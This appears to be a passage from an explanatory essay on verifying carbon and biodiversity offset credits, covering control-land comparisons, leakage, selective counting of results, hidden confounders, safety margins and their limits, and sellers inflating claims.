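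Measured results must be compared with control land to show how much a project contributed. After lobbying, Australia relaxed its entry rules for soil carbon projects in 2021. According to zu Ermgassen and colleagues, projects then received a large number of credits for gains that researchers later attributed mainly to rainfall. The soil may have gained carbon, but it would have gained most of it without the projects.

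The programme also has to count bad results. Suppose that projects with no real effect get estimates with a standard error of 0.3% of their forest a year. Half will appear to have saved forest and half to have lost it. If the programme credits the apparent savings and ignores the apparent losses, it will credit an average of 0.12% a year across all the projects, even though they saved no forest. Carrying negative results forward, so that a project must make up for them before it earns more credits, would remove most of this bias as long as projects couldn't avoid this by leaving.

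Better forecasts can come close to ex post results. Pankhurst applied Verra's new jurisdictional method to old REDD+ projects in Colombia. Its baselines were on average 80% more conservative than the original ones, and its estimates of avoided deforestation closely matched independent ex post evaluations. But the method still relies on past clearing, so it might be less accurate in a country where policy or fire risk changes suddenly.

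### What ex post crediting costs

The main drawback is that a project can't know how many credits it will earn until analysts have measured the control land, which makes it harder to borrow money for rangers or replanting. Swinfield and colleagues point out that credits would not necessarily arrive later, because current methods already wait for measurements inside the project. They suggest that buyers spread their purchases over many projects or that certifiers issue fewer credits as a safety margin.

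Projects would also have far fewer credits to sell and would need higher prices. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* puts forest credits at about $5 to $15 a tonne, and credits from a company that removes carbon dioxide from the air with machines at $500. It argues that prices closer to those of permanent removal would end the financial pressure to inflate baselines. Higher prices would help honest projects survive, but they would also increase the reward for every false credit, so independent baselines would still be needed.

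Leakage can distort the comparison between a project and its control land. Suppose each would lose 200 hectares to clearing without the project. The project stops 100 hectares of clearing, but all of it moves to the control land. The project now loses 100 hectares and the control land loses 300, so the apparent saving is 200 hectares but the real saving is zero. Some evaluators avoid using nearby land as a control, but this doesn't help when changes in timber or crop prices cause clearing farther away. zu Ermgassen and colleagues write that research can't rule out leakage close to 100% in some cases, and recommend pairing projects with efforts to raise yields on existing farmland.

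These matching methods are also vulnerable to hidden confounders, such as an owner's intentions. The methods proved reliable when researchers tested them on simulated landscapes with known deforestation rates, but such a test can't include an influence that nobody thought to simulate.

Small effects are also difficult to detect. If a programme paid only for statistically significant results, most of the REDD+ projects that appeared to reduce deforestation would earn nothing. East Kalimantan would also earn nothing, because *Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?* detected no significant effect there. Paying for the best estimate, even when it is negative, would be fairer to projects, and total payments across a large portfolio would be about right if the errors were mostly independent.

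Ex post crediting is best suited to outcomes that satellites can measure. A programme to increase bird numbers would need to survey birds on the project and control land, before and after. Victoria's offset scheme instead awards its gains in advance. Landholders must report each year that they are doing the promised work, but not that the vegetation is improving as predicted. In the United States, wetland banks receive most of their credits within the first three years, so the regulator has few left to withhold if a wetland's condition declines later, as it often does.

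### Where caution fails

A safety margin covers only the errors that the model accounts for. In the earlier forest example, ecologists fitted a straight line to wildlife benefit at carbon densities between 0 and 40, but the true benefit peaked at a density of 200. Suppose they had surveyed 41 plots, one at each whole-number density, with a typical error of 5. At a density of 350, the line predicts a benefit of 316, with a 95% lower bound of about 280, but the true benefit is 44. The bound is too high because it assumes that the relationship stays straight beyond the surveyed densities. An AI planner that maximized the lower bound would still choose the overgrown plantation.

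Sellers can also respond to the margin. A seller who expects a flat 20% deduction can claim 125 tonnes instead of 100 and still receive 100 credits. If the deduction is 1.645 times the reported error, cutting that error from 20% to 10% raises the credits on a 100-tonne claim from 67 to 84. This is a useful incentive if the seller pays for better measurements. But a consultant could get the same reduction in reported error by treating neighbouring map squares as independent when their errors are similar. The programme should therefore calculate the uncertainty itself, or hire someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result.

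Caution can also harm wildlife, because lower bounds favour well-studied places and could direct money away from tropical forests with many species and few survey plots. Waiting for better data can do harm too. The hypothetical frontier park would save 15,000 hectares over a decade, and delaying it by three years would lose about 4,500 of them. Waiting is worthwhile only if the new data could change the decision and improve the result enough to outweigh the loss from delay. An agency could often protect the forest straight away and use the following years of monitoring to decide how many credits, if any, to issue.
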